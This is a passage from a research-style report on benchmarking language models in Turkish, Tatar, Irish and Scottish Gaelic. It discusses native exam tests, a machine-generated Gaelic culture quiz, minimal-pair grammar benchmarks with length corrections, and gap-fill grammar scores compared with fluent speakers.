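- In grammar correction, the model has to repair a faulty Turkish sentence. The best open-weight model scored 46 out of 100. GPT-5 scored 29 and the much smaller GPT-4.1 mini 63, which suggests that a model can lose marks for reasons other than weak Turkish, such as rewriting more of the sentence than it needs to.

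### Not knowing the fact, or not understanding the question

A model may get a local question wrong because it has not learned the fact, or because it has learned the fact but handles the language poorly. TUMLU has an example of the second case. Crimean Tatar is written in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and Isbarov and colleagues tested models on the same questions in each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 80.0% correctly in Latin script and 66.1% in Cyrillic. One large collection of web text has about eleven times as many Crimean Tatar words in Latin script as in Cyrillic.

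Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, tried to separate the two causes in 13 languages, not including Turkish, Irish or Gaelic. The questions about local culture came from native tests, most of them built on exams. The Greek ones, for example, are from GreekMMLU, a counterpart of TurkishMMLU. Native speakers kept only the questions that depended on local culture, and a model then translated these into English. For comparison, the study used culturally agnostic questions from Global MMLU, in English and in each local language.

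They estimated each model's ability from about 80 models' answers, using a standard formula from educational testing:

Pr(correct) = σ(θ − b)

Here b is the difficulty of the question, which they assume to be the same in both languages, and θ is the model's ability on that kind of question in that language. As in the regression on translation errors, σ turns the result into a probability. For each model they then calculated:

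- the gap on agnostic questions, θ in the local language minus θ in English
- the gap on cultural questions, calculated in the same way
- the second gap minus the first, which they call the knowledge gap

The agnostic gap was negative in every case, so the models were better at English. For Bengali and Greek it averaged −0.95, so a model with a 50% chance of answering a question correctly in English had a 28% chance in the local language. On cultural questions the average gap was −0.26, which lowers a 50% chance to 44%. The knowledge gap was positive for 98% of the combinations of model and language. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models often access local knowledge more easily through the local language, but that weak command of the language hides this in the raw scores.

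However, the design allows another explanation. The agnostic questions were written in English and the cultural ones in the local language. If translation makes questions harder, models will score lower on agnostic questions in the local language and on cultural questions in English, and both effects enlarge the knowledge gap. Zhang and colleagues used only translations that native speakers had rated as good, which should reduce the problem but not remove it. Their main warning to test makers still holds, that a low score on questions about Greek culture asked in Greek may largely reflect a model's weakness in Greek.

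### What exam questions leave out

A native exam has less local content than its name suggests. In TurkishMMLU, mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology make up 49% of the test questions, and history and Turkish language and literature together make up 24%. In the Kyrgyz test, the same four subjects make up 65%, and history, language and literature 25%. One of its mathematics questions asks how much Askar must pay to send 600 soms if the post office charges 10%. The answer, 60 soms, requires no knowledge of Kyrgyzstan. An average over all subjects is therefore a poor measure of local knowledge, and the scores for individual subjects are more useful.

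The history and literature questions follow a state curriculum, which sets out what a ministry wants every pupil in the country to know. People also know things that no exam covers, such as what to say to a neighbour whose father has died, which foods belong to which holiday, or how the next village got its name. Devine and colleagues had this kind of knowledge in mind when they complained about translated tests. It is less likely than exam material to appear many times on the web, and high scores on TurkishMMLU don't show that a model has it.

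A multiple-choice school exam also requires no writing. Models answered most of TUMLU's Crimean Tatar questions correctly, but when Isbarov and colleagues ran the models' explanations through Google's language detector, it classified only a small part of the text as Crimean Tatar. Most was a mixture of Crimean Tatar and Turkish. The detector may confuse two such similar languages, but a model that writes in the wrong language loses no marks when only the letter of the option counts. IRLBench, which draws on Ireland's school-leaving exams, avoids this problem by asking for written answers.

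The last difficulty is that the questions are public. Yüksel and colleagues acknowledge that some may have been in models' training data, even though the ministry's platform doesn't display the correct answers next to the questions. They kept the options in their original order, so a model could in principle have memorised that the answer to a certain question is C. Isbarov and colleagues shuffled the options, which prevents a model from relying on a memorised letter but not on the memorised text of the answer. TurkishMMLU has also been available as a dataset since 2024, and two later benchmarks have reused it, so models trained since then are more likely to have had it in their training data. Because new national exams appear every year, researchers could avoid this problem by testing a model only on papers from after its training ended.

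Scores on national exams also can't be compared between countries. TUMLU's Kazakh mathematics questions are for middle schools, while the Turkish and Uzbek ones are modelled on university entrance exams. The gap between Claude's 96% in Kazakh mathematics and its 77% in Turkish mathematics reflects differences between the exams more than differences between the languages.

### Questions generated from a Gaelic podcast

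For Gaelic, Devine and colleagues wanted questions about folklore, place names and history, and they wanted many more than one expert could write. They had the transcripts of *An Litir Bheag*, the podcast for learners that also served for their translation task, and they had a language model turn these into a quiz. GPT-5.2 did nearly all the work:

| Step | What GPT-5.2 did | What was left |
|---|---|---|
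| Start | | 908 transcripts |
| Choose transcripts | Rated each from 1 to 5 for its relevance to Gaelic culture; those below 4 dropped out | 713 transcripts |
| Write questions | Wrote 1 to 10 questions and answers per transcript, in Gaelic with an English translation | 6,802 questions |
| Filter questions | Rated each from 1 to 5 for whether someone could answer it without the transcript; those below 4 in either language dropped out | 1,087 questions from 440 transcripts |
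| Add wrong options | Reread the transcript and wrote three plausible wrong answers for each question | 1,087 four-option questions |

The selection of transcripts removed episodes with little about the culture, such as autobiographical ones. The question filter removed the most, rejecting 84% of the questions. Devine and colleagues instructed GPT-5.2 to make every question understandable by itself, but found that it occasionally wrote questions about details that mean nothing to someone who hasn't heard the episode. Their instructions for the filter give the example of a question that mentions "the man" instead of naming Robert the Bruce. Finally, the program shuffled the answer options.

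A Gaelic expert checked some of the finished questions, but Devine and colleagues don't report how many the expert checked or how many had faults. In defence of the method, they cite an analysis of 10,000 generated instructions in 13 Indian languages, over 99.7% of which were of high or moderate quality. Several of those languages have far more text online than Gaelic. GPT-5.2 is also not a strong writer of Gaelic. It scored 43.3% on the expert's grammar questions with Gaelic instructions, far below the fluent speakers' average. Some of the cultural questions may therefore contain bad Gaelic. That matters less for a test of facts than for a test of grammar, but a good score is not evidence that a model has mastered Gaelic as people write it.

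These are some of the scores on the Gaelic version, published in April 2026. The last column uses the correction for guessing on four-option questions:

| Model | Score | Estimated share of answers known |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 91.4% | 88% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 91.2% | 88% |
| GPT-5 | 85.3% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.5% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 56% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 58.3% | 44% |
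| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.3% | 20% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 34.9% | 13% |

Only the two Gemini 3 models passed 90%. Most models did better on the English version, with an average of 73.3% compared with 63.8%.

Devine and colleagues believe these scores are inflated, because the best model got only 83.3% on the human-written grammar questions. This is fairly weak evidence, since one test covers facts and the other covers word forms, and a model could easily do better on one than the other. No Gaelic speakers took the cultural test, so nobody knows whether a fluent speaker would score above or below 91%.

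There are better reasons to suspect that the test is too easy. Some models may have been trained on the transcripts, a risk that the translation task shares. A model wrote the wrong options to sound plausible, and models may be good at spotting such inventions. Researchers could test this by showing a model the four options without the question. A score well above 25% would mean that the options alone help identify the answer. The filter may also have favoured famous facts, because GPT-5.2 was instructed to give top marks to "a good general knowledge question". A question about Robert the Bruce would pass more easily than one about a local bard, even though the question about the bard is a better test of Gaelic knowledge.

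GPT-5.2 was also one of the 19 models that took the test, and Devine and colleagues warn that this may have inflated its score, because models tend to prefer text they wrote themselves. If it did, the advantage was small. GPT-5.2 came seventh, behind the older GPT-5 and even GPT-5 Mini, and got a third of its own questions wrong. It had the transcript when it wrote the questions but not when it answered them. It also scored 26 points below GPT-5 on the grammar questions. Devine and colleagues ran the models at their default settings, so differences in how much each one reasons by default may partly explain these gaps.

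GPT-5.2 probably marked few badly wrong answers as correct. If it had marked many, a model that knew the facts would have lost marks on those questions, but two Gemini models, which come from another company, agreed with more than 91% of the answer key. Such errors could be more common if the Gemini models share GPT-5.2's misconceptions.

Devine and colleagues argue that a generated test can still rank models correctly even if its scores are too high. The same five models lead both the cultural test and the grammar test, and the published Gaelic scores for all 19 models give a rank correlation of 0.80, where 1 would mean an identical order. But some models rank very differently on the two tests. Claude Haiku 4.5 tied for seventh in grammar and came 18th in culture, while GLM 4.7 rose from 16th in grammar to tenth in culture. The cultural test has 1,087 questions, so chance in its results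 can't explain much of these differences. Someone choosing a mid-range model would be misled by using the grammar ranking for a Gaelic quiz or the cultural ranking for correcting learners' Gaelic.

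## Minimal pairs: choosing the grammatical sentence

Linguists use minimal pairs to test the ability to notice a grammatical error, such as a wrong ending in Turkish, in a sentence whose meaning is clear. The two sentences in a pair differ in one grammatical point, and only one is acceptable. Knowledge of the world helps little, because both sentences usually mean the same thing.

In 2020, Warstadt and colleagues turned the method into BLiMP, an English benchmark with 67 sets of 1,000 pairs. Researchers have since made similar benchmarks for other languages, including Russian, Japanese, Chinese, Turkish and Irish, according to *BLiMP-RO* (2026), a Romanian version.

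### Comparing probabilities

A language model predicts text from left to right. At each point it gives every possible next word a probability (strictly, every next token, which can be a word or a piece of one). Multiplying these gives the probability of a whole sentence:

P(sentence) = P(word 1) · P(word 2 | word 1) · P(word 3 | words 1 and 2) · …

The products are tiny, so programs add logarithms instead. A model passes a pair when

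log P(good sentence) > log P(bad sentence)

and its score is the percentage of pairs it passes. Tossing a coin would get 50%.

Başar and colleagues use the pair *Bu şarkıya bayılıyorum*, "I love this song", and the incorrect *Bu şarkıyı bayılıyorum*. Most Turkish verbs that take an object require the accusative, here *şarkıyı*, but *bayılmak*, like *bakmak* ("to look at"), requires the dative, *şarkıya*. With invented probabilities, the calculation looks like this:

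| Sentence | *Bu* | "song" | *bayılıyorum* | Product | Natural log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Bu şarkıya bayılıyorum* (good) | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.01 | 0.0000002 | −15.4 |
| *Bu şarkıyı bayılıyorum* (bad) | 0.01 | 0.006 | 0.0001 | 0.000000006 | −18.9 |

After *Bu*, the model gives the accusative three times the probability of the dative, because more verbs take the accusative and the verb comes later. But *bayılıyorum* is a hundred times as likely after the dative, so the grammatical sentence is 33 times as probable overall and the model passes. A model that hadn't learned which case *bayılmak* takes would give the verb about the same probability in both sentences, and would fail because the accusative is more likely after *Bu*.

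This kind of scoring uses no instructions that a model could misunderstand and no replies that a program could misread. These two problems distorted several of the Turkish and Gaelic scores in other tests. However, the method requires the model's probabilities, which companies usually don't share when they offer a model only as an online service.

### Sixteen points of Turkish grammar

TurBLiMP has 1,000 pairs for each of 16 phenomena. The table shows how two models from 2025 or earlier scored on six of them. EuroLLM 9B, a mid-sized model trained on 35 mostly European languages, had the highest average of the 13 models tested, 93.8%. The other model learned Turkish from only 5 MB of text, about as much as a handful of novels.

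| Phenomenon | Good | Bad | 5 MB model | EuroLLM 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular forms | *… hemen ölür* ("die immediately") | *… hemen öler* | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Passives | *Sabah okul bahçesinde koşuldu* ("There was running in the school yard in the morning") | *Sabah öğrenciler tarafından okul bahçesinde koşuldu* (adds "by the students") | 100.0% | 99.7% |
| Quantifiers | *Mağazada ayakkabı denedim* ("I tried on shoes in the shop") | *Mağazada çoğu ayakkabı denedim* (adds "most") | 99.0% | 98.9% |
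| Subject agreement | *Doktorlar … değiller* ("Doctors … do not") | *Doktor … değiller* | 44.4% | 93.7% |
| Ellipsis | *… pantolonu Cem seçti* ("… and Cem chose the trousers") | *… Cem pantolonu seçti* | 33.0% | 73.2% |
| Determiners | *… bir tatlı yedim* ("I ate a dessert …") | *… tatlı yedim* | 18.1% | 93.3% |

Başar and colleagues wrote ten pairs by hand for each phenomenon. They then used BERTurk, a small Turkish model, to generate replacement words, checked these, and expanded each set to 100 pairs. A program substituted more words to reach 1,000. The pairs in a set are therefore very similar, and provide much less information than 1,000 independent pairs would. On quantifiers, no model scored above 99.0% and six scored exactly that. One faulty sentence among the 100, copied into ten variants, would produce this result.

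To check that the contrasts are real, 30 native speakers rated sentences from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). For every phenomenon, at least 26 of the 30 rated the grammatical sentences higher on average than the ungrammatical ones, and for 11 of the 16 phenomena all 30 did. They rated single sentences instead of choosing between two, and only six sentences per phenomenon, so there is no human accuracy to compare with the models' scores.

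Ellipsis was the hardest phenomenon for the models, with scores from 14.9% to 87.5%, although 27 of the 30 speakers rated the good sentences higher. Turkish speakers can leave out the first of two identical verbs if both halves of the sentence have the same word order. In *Mağazada ceketi Pelin ve pantolonu Cem seçti*, "In the shop, Pelin chose the jacket and Cem the trousers", the object comes before the subject both times. The bad sentence ends in *Cem pantolonu seçti*, which is wrong here but would be the most ordinary word order on its own. A model that relies on nearby words will therefore pick the bad sentence. This would explain why several models scored well below 50%, since guessing on 1,000 pairs would almost never produce such low scores.

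Başar and colleagues think the cause can't be a general difficulty with word order, because models did very well on scrambling, another phenomenon that changes the order. But in the scrambling pair they print, only the good sentence has the ordinary order, so the same habit of preferring that order would lead to the right answer.

### Why 5 MB of text is enough for 100%

The model trained on 5 MB belongs to Goldfish, a series of small models each trained on a single language. Five megabytes is a few novels' worth of text, too little to master the Turkish passive, and the model's perfect score comes mostly from sentence length. Each additional word multiplies a sentence's probability by a number below 1, so a shorter sentence tends to be more probable whether or not it is grammatical. For passives, quantifiers and negative polarity items (words such as *hiç*, "ever", that need a negated verb),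 the bad sentences contain an extra word or phrase, so any model that favours short sentences passes. For determiners, the good sentence is longer because it includes *bir*, "a", and the same preference gives a score of 18.1%.

Irregular forms are easy for a different reason. *Öler*, which isn't a Turkish word, results from applying the usual rule for one-syllable verbs to an exception. Even 5 MB of text probably contains *ölür* ("dies") and hardly ever *öler*, so a model can pass by recognising the form that appeared in its training text.

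Without these four phenomena, the small model's average falls from 63.3% to 51.6%, which is about chance, while EuroLLM's falls only from 93.8% to 92.1%. Sentence length therefore inflates the scores of weak models far more than those of strong ones.

BERTurk has the opposite bias and favors longer sentences, because it fills in hidden words using the text on both sides, and longer sentences give it more clues. It scored 99.3% on determiners but 81.3% on passives, on which the smallest Goldfish model scored 100%.

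Başar and colleagues also checked how much such effects matter across the whole test. For four models, they found that differences in sentence length and in the number of pieces the model splits the critical word into together explained very little of the variation in the log probability gap. A related worry is that models split words at points unrelated to Turkish suffixes. *Unuttuğunu*, "that he forgot", has four parts, *unut-tuğ-un-u*, but on 400 such words the four models' splits matched the real parts between 0.5% and 9.8% of the time. The match rates of the two strongest models fell between those of the two weakest, so poor splitting doesn't explain which models did well.

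Researchers have two common corrections for length. One is the syntactic log-odds ratio, or SLOR, which Pauls and Klein proposed in 2012:

SLOR = (log P(sentence) − sum of log P(each word by itself)) / length

Subtracting the second term removes the advantage of common words, and dividing removes the advantage of short sentences. Başar and colleagues used SLOR to check how closely the models' preferences followed the speakers' ratings. Only BERTurk's correlation was statistically significant, at 0.65 with plain log probabilities and 0.56 with SLOR.

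The simpler correction divides by the number of bytes, the units in which a computer stores text. It is the main measure in *TatBLiMP* (Saetov and Gaynullin, 2026), a test for Tatar, a relative of Turkish with about five million speakers. A plain Latin letter takes one byte, while Cyrillic letters and the Turkish *ş* and *ı* take two. *Bu şarkıya bayılıyorum* has 26 bytes, and the version with *şarkıyı* has 27. The invented probabilities above give −15.4/26 = −0.59 and −18.9/27 = −0.70, so the grammatical sentence still scores higher.

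In Tatar the correction lowered every model's score, and it lowered the scores of the large general models most:

| Model | Plain score | Score per byte |
|---|---|---|
| TATlit 478M (trained only on Tatar) | 97.5% | 95.8% |
| Goldfish 125M (trained only on Tatar) | 97.4% | 95.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 92.4% | 83.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 88.9% | 80.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.1% | 70.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 80.3% | 67.7% |

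Saetov and Gaynullin consider log probability per byte the sharper measure because it removes the advantage of short sentences. But it can favor a longer sentence that is less probable. Suppose a 20-byte sentence has a log probability of −20, or −1 per byte. Adding a ten-byte word with a log probability of −5 gives −25 over 30 bytes, or −0.83 per byte. The longer sentence scores higher, and a wrongly inserted word can cause this as easily as a correct one. Part of the large models' drop may therefore come from dividing by byte length. Both measures put the Tatar models in the same order, which is better evidence for that ranking than either one alone.

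### Changing the word order

Başar and colleagues also tested whether a model that knows the case rule still applies it when the sentence changes shape. They wrote 100 pairs like the one about the song in each of the six possible Turkish word orders. The table shows each order with its share in a collection of written Turkish:

| Order | Good sentence | Share in written text | EuroLLM 9B | BERTurk |
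|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-object-verb | *Ben bu şarkıya bayılıyorum* | 59.5% | 97% | 99% |
| Object-verb-subject | *Bu şarkıya bayılıyorum ben* | 22.4% | 89% | 100% |
| Verb-subject-object | *Bayılıyorum ben bu şarkıya* | 6.8% | 82% | 96% |
| Subject-verb-object | *Ben bayılıyorum bu şarkıya* | 5.9% | 91% | 98% |
| Object-subject-verb | *Bu şarkıya ben bayılıyorum* | 4.5% | 81% | 99% |
| Verb-object-subject | *Bayılıyorum bu şarkıya ben* | 0.9% | 84% | 96% |

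At least 29 of the 30 speakers rated the correct case higher in each of these orders. EuroLLM's score fell by up to 16 points, which is too much to attribute to chance even with 100 pairs. How well it applies the rule seems to depend on how common the sentence pattern is. BERTurk's scores hardly changed, perhaps because it can use the verb to apply the rule whether the verb comes before or after the noun. Its one large drop was to 74%, on sentences with two objects in the rarest order.

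A second experiment put each sentence inside another one, such as *Bu şarkıya bayıldığımı sanıyor*, "She thinks that I love this song". EuroLLM's score fell from 97.6% on the plain sentences to 89% on the embedded ones, and to 77% with the suffix *-ken*, "while". BERTurk stayed at 97% or 98%. The speakers were less sure about some of the embedded sentences, and Başar and colleagues acknowledge that a few of these are odd in meaning. For example, "She left while I was loving this song" is strange whatever the case of the noun. This experiment is therefore weaker evidence than the one on word order.

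### Pairs made by a program for 101 languages

Writing pairs by hand takes experts, and most languages have few. Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues (2026), in *MultiBLiMP 1.0*, automated the work and produced 128,321 pairs in 101 languages. Their program goes through four steps:

1. It searches Universal Dependencies, a collection of sentences whose grammar linguists have labelled, for sentences with a noun as subject.
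2. It counts how often subjects and verbs match in each language, to find out whether a mismatch is an error there.
3. It swaps the verb for another form, which it finds in UniMorph or in the labelled sentences, so that "The boys walk" becomes "The boys walks".
4. It keeps at most 100 pairs for each kind of agreement.

Turkish shows why the second step matters. *Oğlanlar yürüyorlar* and *Oğlanlar yürüyor* both mean "The boys are walking", but the second, which has a singular verb, is more common. When a plural subject came before its verb in the Turkish data, the verb was plural only 16.1% of the time. A program that copied the English pattern would have marked the singular verb as wrong and penalized models for preferring a correct sentence. Singular subjects had a singular verb 97.5% of the time, so the Turkish pairs can test agreement only with singular subjects.

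Because MultiBLiMP is built automatically, it tests only whether verbs and participles agree with their subjects in number, person and gender. This kind of agreement is most common in Indo-European languages, a bias that Jumelet and colleagues acknowledge. The benchmark is also fairly easy. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) points out that Goldfish models average 95.8% on the European languages. Gemma 3 27B scored 97.2% on the 1,742 Turkish pairs.

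The program found only 28 pairs for Irish and 66 for Gaelic. Llama 3 8B passed 23 of the Irish pairs (82.1%), but with so few pairs its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 64% to 92%. McGiff and colleagues consider the Irish part too small and too basic to judge a model by.

The larger samples give clearer results. On 1,120 Welsh pairs, a Goldfish model trained only on Welsh scored 99.4%, ahead of Llama 3 70B (94.0%) and Gemma 3 27B (90.3%). Jumelet and colleagues conclude that small regional projects may serve neglected languages better than inclusion in a giant multilingual model. This is sound for grammatical agreement, though a tiny model that can tell right verb forms from wrong ones can't do much else. They also found that the training that turns a model into a chatbot lowered scores by about 3.3 points, so the versions that do best on this kind of test are ones that few people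 chat with.

Automated pairs can test more than agreement. *BLiMPPI* (Güven, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) tests negative polarity items with 12,866 pairs in 33 languages, including Turkish but not Irish or Gaelic. One Turkish pair contrasts *Ahmet hiçbir şey yapmadı*, "Ahmet didn't do anything", with the incorrect *Ahmet hiçbir şey yaptı*, which lacks the negative suffix *-ma*. TurBLiMP tests the same rule by adding a word to the bad sentence, so a preference for short sentences helps a model choose correctly. That preference doesn't help with the BLiMPPI pair, because both sentences have the same number of words and the bad one is slightly shorter.

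Güven and colleagues also ran a simple program that predicts each word from the few words before it, using counts from a text. If that program picks the grammatical sentence in a pair, the pair doesn't require much grammar. The large models had more trouble with the pairs that the simple program got wrong. Comparing models with such a program is a useful check that TurBLiMP lacks.

### Irish pairs and the A-or-B question

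Irish-BLiMP covers far more Irish grammar than MultiBLiMP does. Three fluent speakers wrote its 1,020 pairs, ten for each point of grammar, and at least two fluent speakers reviewed each pair. The points come from Irish grammar books, and the pairs follow the official written standard. The points fall into eleven categories, and verb forms make up 30% of the pairs.

| Category | Pairs | Good | Bad | Rule |
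|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb forms | 310 | *Baineadh geit aisti* ("She got a fright") | *Bhaineadh geit aisti* | This past form has no lenition |
| Adverbs and modifiers | 80 | *go hannamh* ("rarely") | *go annamh* | *Go* adds *h* before a vowel |
| *Is* and *bí* ("to be") | 60 | *Is cluichire mé* ("I am a gamer") | *Tá mé cluichire* | A noun after "to be" requires *is* |
| Questions and negation | 50 | *An labhraíonn tú Gaeilge?* ("Do you speak Irish?") | *Ar labhraíonn tú Gaeilge?* | Present-tense questions use *an* |
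| Numbers | 30 | *Ochtar fear* ("eight men") | *Ochtar fhear* | *Ochtar* doesn't cause lenition |

McGiff and colleagues wanted to include GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which don't show the probability of a sentence. So they gave each model both sentences, labelled A and B, and asked it to choose. For the commercial models, a program checked whether the reply was the right letter. For open-weight models, it compared the probabilities of the answers "A" and "B". This measurement differs from TurBLiMP's because the result depends on whether a model can interpret the question and match each letter to its sentence, as well as on its grammatical ability.

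These are the results from 2025:

| | Score | Share known, after correcting for guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Three native speakers | 90.1% | 80% |
| GPT-5 | 73.5% | 47% |
| GPT-5, after five solved examples | 81.1% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 67.1% | 34% |
| Open-weight models, average | 50.7% | 1% |

The Irish speakers beat every model in all 11 categories. McGiff and colleagues contrast this with English BLiMP, which they describe as hard for people too. But *BLiMP-RO* reports that individual raters agreed with BLiMP's labels in 88.6% of their judgements, so people do about equally well on both tests, and only the models' performance differs between English and Irish.

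The speakers agreed on 77.3% of the pairs. If this means that all three chose the same sentence, the figure is close to the 73% expected if each made mistakes independently. Most of their errors would then be individual slips or differences in usage rather than signs of faulty pairs.

GPT-5 would probably have scored higher with more reasoning. McGiff and colleagues set its reasoning to the minimum or turned it off, and a model might work out a grammar rule with exceptions if it had a few steps to do so. The blogger caideiseach, in *Silicon in Irish (Part 2)*, reports similar scores for models that answered over 1,100 other Irish grammar questions without reasoning, with 73.1% for Claude 3.5 and 71.8% for GPT-4.1. Stronger models have appeared since, and Irish-BLiMP is now one of five tests on the Irish LLM Leaderboard, according to University College Cork's *Open Day Presentation*.

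The open-weight models' low scores on the A-or-B question don't show that the models have no grasp of Irish grammar. Their scores were in or near the 47% to 53% range that random guessing would nearly always produce on 1,020 pairs. But Llama 4 Scout's score rose from 47.2% to 68.7% when the prompt began with five solved examples. Five examples can't teach a model Irish, so it must already have had a fair amount of ability that the first score didn't reflect. Llama 3 8B also chose correctly on 23 of 28 MultiBLiMP pairs, which suggests some ability in Irish, though those pairs were easier.

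Researchers disagree about whether it is fairer to ask a model which sentence is grammatical or to compare the probabilities it gives each sentence. Jumelet and colleagues cite a 2023 study that found GPT-3 judged grammar poorly when asked, a 2024 study that got better results by comparing probabilities, and a 2025 study that found asking works better for larger models. Asking also creates its own errors. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given a description of the grammar rule along with the pair, it often wrote an explanation instead of a letter, and the program marked the answer wrong.

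The same doubt applies to the paper's finding that extra training in Irish didn't help. UCCIX, a version of Llama 2 13B with additional training on Irish text, scored 0.2 points below the original. McGiff and colleagues suggest that the amount of Irish text was too small. But both models were near chance, and solved examples didn't clearly help Llama 2. If neither model could handle the A-or-B question, the test couldn't have detected an improvement in Irish. Both models are open-weight, so it would be easy to compare the probabilities they assign to the sentences themselves, which would better show whether the training helped.

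### A list of phenomena from English

Saetov and Gaynullin took 15 of the 16 grammatical phenomena in their Tatar test from TurBLiMP, which had in turn taken several from the English BLiMP. The one they added is the rule that a noun stays singular after a number, so "five books" is literally "five book". They call the resulting selection "genuinely anglocentric", and their main example of what it omits is vowel harmony.

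In Turkic languages, the vowels of a suffix adapt to those of the word before it, which is called vowel harmony. The Turkish plural of *kitap*, "book", is *kitaplar*, and the plural of *ev*, "house", is *evler*. Tatar has the same kind of rule, and *kitaplär* for "books" would sound wrong to any speaker. Neither Saetov and Gaynullin's test nor TurBLiMP has a pair that tests this. The English list doesn't include it because English has no vowel harmony.

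A second rule also excluded vowel harmony. The bad sentence in each Tatar pair may contain only real words, used wrongly, and a word that breaks vowel harmony is never a real word. Without this rule, a model could pass simply because the bad word never appeared in its training data, as the 5 MB model seems to have done with *öler*. Saetov and Gaynullin now think their rule goes too far. *Kitaplar* and *kitaplär* differ by one vowel and both look like possible words, so they expect a preference for the first to reflect knowledge of harmony. They propose a second set of pairs that controls for how common the words are, with scores reported both with and without the correction for length.

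The result for *öler* suggests that these controls may not be enough for common words, since a model could still pass if it had memorized *kitaplar*. Invented roots, like those in the suffix tasks of Ismayilzada and colleagues, would prevent this.

The other gaps that Saetov and Gaynullin list include suffix order and the endings that show how the speaker knows something, which are also central to Turkish. Models trained mainly on Tatar already pass nearly everything on the borrowed list, so most of the pairs no longer separate good models from excellent ones. The lowest score on any phenomenon was Qwen3 32B's 51.2%, on pairs meant to test "island effects", a restriction on question words well known from English. Saetov and Gaynullin admit that these pairs test where a question word stands in a Tatar clause, a contrast the language "barely has".

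The objection applies much less to Irish-BLiMP. Its categories come from grammars of Irish, and its ungrammatical sentences can contain forms that aren't words, such as *nlampa* for "lamp", so initial mutations appear throughout.

### Recognising an error and writing correctly

A high score on minimal pairs shows that a model can tell a right form from a wrong one when it sees both. Saetov and Gaynullin warn that it doesn't show that the model writes good Tatar. The scoring method supports their warning, since a model passes a pair whether the good sentence is a thousand times as probable as the bad one or only slightly more probable. If the odds between *şarkıya* and *şarkıyı* before the same verb were 51 to 49, a model that picked its words in proportion to their probabilities would pass the pair but write the wrong form almost half the time.

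When writing, a model also has more than two choices. It has to choose the right form over every other word, including English words and forms that the test writer never thought of. Saetov and Gaynullin worry most that models trained mainly on English will write Tatar sentences with an English structure, and a test that only has a model compare two finished sentences can't show whether it does this.

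A model that fails a pair may also still write correctly, because it can avoid the difficulty. In the worked example, the model was more likely to continue *Bu* with the accusative *şarkıyı*, but it could then finish the sentence correctly with *seviyorum*, "I like", which takes the accusative. A model may also never need an impersonal passive. A low score on a rare construction is therefore weak evidence about everyday text, but a low score on case endings or mutations, which occur in nearly every sentence, is a serious warning.

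The Greek test by Perros and colleagues and the suffix tasks by Ismayilzada and colleagues measured both writing and recognising, and their results suggest that writing is usually harder.

Minimal pairs remain attractive because they are quick to run. Saetov and Gaynullin's 478M model took 37 seconds to get through all 1,248 Tatar pairs, and they can repeat the test at any point during training. Judging the Tatar the model writes would take a speaker's time for every new version.

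## Gap-fill questions written by a grammarian

A gap-fill question gives a sentence with a blank and several forms to choose from. It resembles a minimal pair, but with four options a guesser gets about a quarter of the questions right instead of half. People and commercial chatbots can take the same test. GaelEval's grammar test has 120 such questions in Gaelic. Devine and colleagues gave them to 19 models and 35 people, and concluded that the best model had overtaken fluent speakers.

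### From a grammar book to a question

A Gaelic expert wrote the questions with the help of *Scottish Gaelic: A Comprehensive Grammar* (2024) by William Lamb, one of GaelEval's co-authors. The expert looked for edge cases and for constructions that go wrong when someone translates word for word from English. One edge case is the long-distance relative clause, as in "the man who Màiri thinks Iain saw", where "who" belongs to a verb further down the sentence. The questions fall into 16 categories:

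| Questions in each category | Categories |
|---|---|
| 17 | Noun forms |
| 12 | Verbal nouns |
| 11 | Adjectives |
| 10 | Formulaic expressions; questions and tags |
| 9 | Prepositions; pronouns |
| 7 | Tense and mood; impersonals and passives |
| 5 | Adverbials; conjunctions and particles; relative clauses |
| 4 | Clefts ("It was Màiri who ...") |
| 3 | Colours; determiners; numerals |

Devine and colleagues chose to cover many points of grammar with few questions each, and they had to keep the test short enough for people, who took a median of 34 minutes. The scores for single categories are therefore imprecise. With three questions on numerals, a model can only score 0, 33, 67 or 100%. Because the expert looked for hard cases, a score of 80% doesn't mean that a model gets a fifth of its ordinary Gaelic wrong.

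In the question *Chunnaic Màiri ___* ("Mary saw the blood"), the right answer is *an fhuil* and the wrong options are *am fuil*, *am fhuil* and *na fala*. A model that knows the noun needs lenition can discard *am fuil* and *na fala*, but it also needs the rule that the article before *fh* is *an*. Without that rule, it will be right half the time by guessing between the remaining two. Such partial knowledge can lift a score well above the 25% expected from chance, even if the model hasn't mastered any rule completely.

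Programs that generate errors rarely produce options this close. ScaLA, a test of grammatical acceptability in the Nordic languages, German, Dutch and English, makes its bad sentences by deleting a word or swapping two neighbouring words. Neither change would turn *an fhuil* into *am fhuil* in a Gaelic sentence. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026), a critique of Icelandic tests, reports that ScaLA's makers created the bad sentences without native speakers, and that some of the sentences ScaLA labels correct contain errors.

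### The scores

Each model received one question at a time, after a short set of standing instructions. A program then gave a point only if the answer matched the expected one exactly. It is unclear whether the expected answer was the full option, such as *b. an fhuil*, as Devine and colleagues describe it, or only the letter, as in the instructions in their appendix. The code they have promised to publish should settle this.

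They published the results in April 2026, and Devine and colleagues presented them at a refereed workshop in Mallorca that May. They ran every model twice, once with the instructions in Gaelic and once in English:

| | Instructions in Gaelic | Instructions in English |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 83.3% | 80.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 79.2% | 77.5% |
| Fluent speakers (30) | – | 78.1% |
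| GPT-5 | 69.2% | 71.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.7% | 62.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.2% | 50.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 45.0% | 42.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 45.0% | 40.0% |
| GPT OSS 20B | 29.2% | 22.5% |

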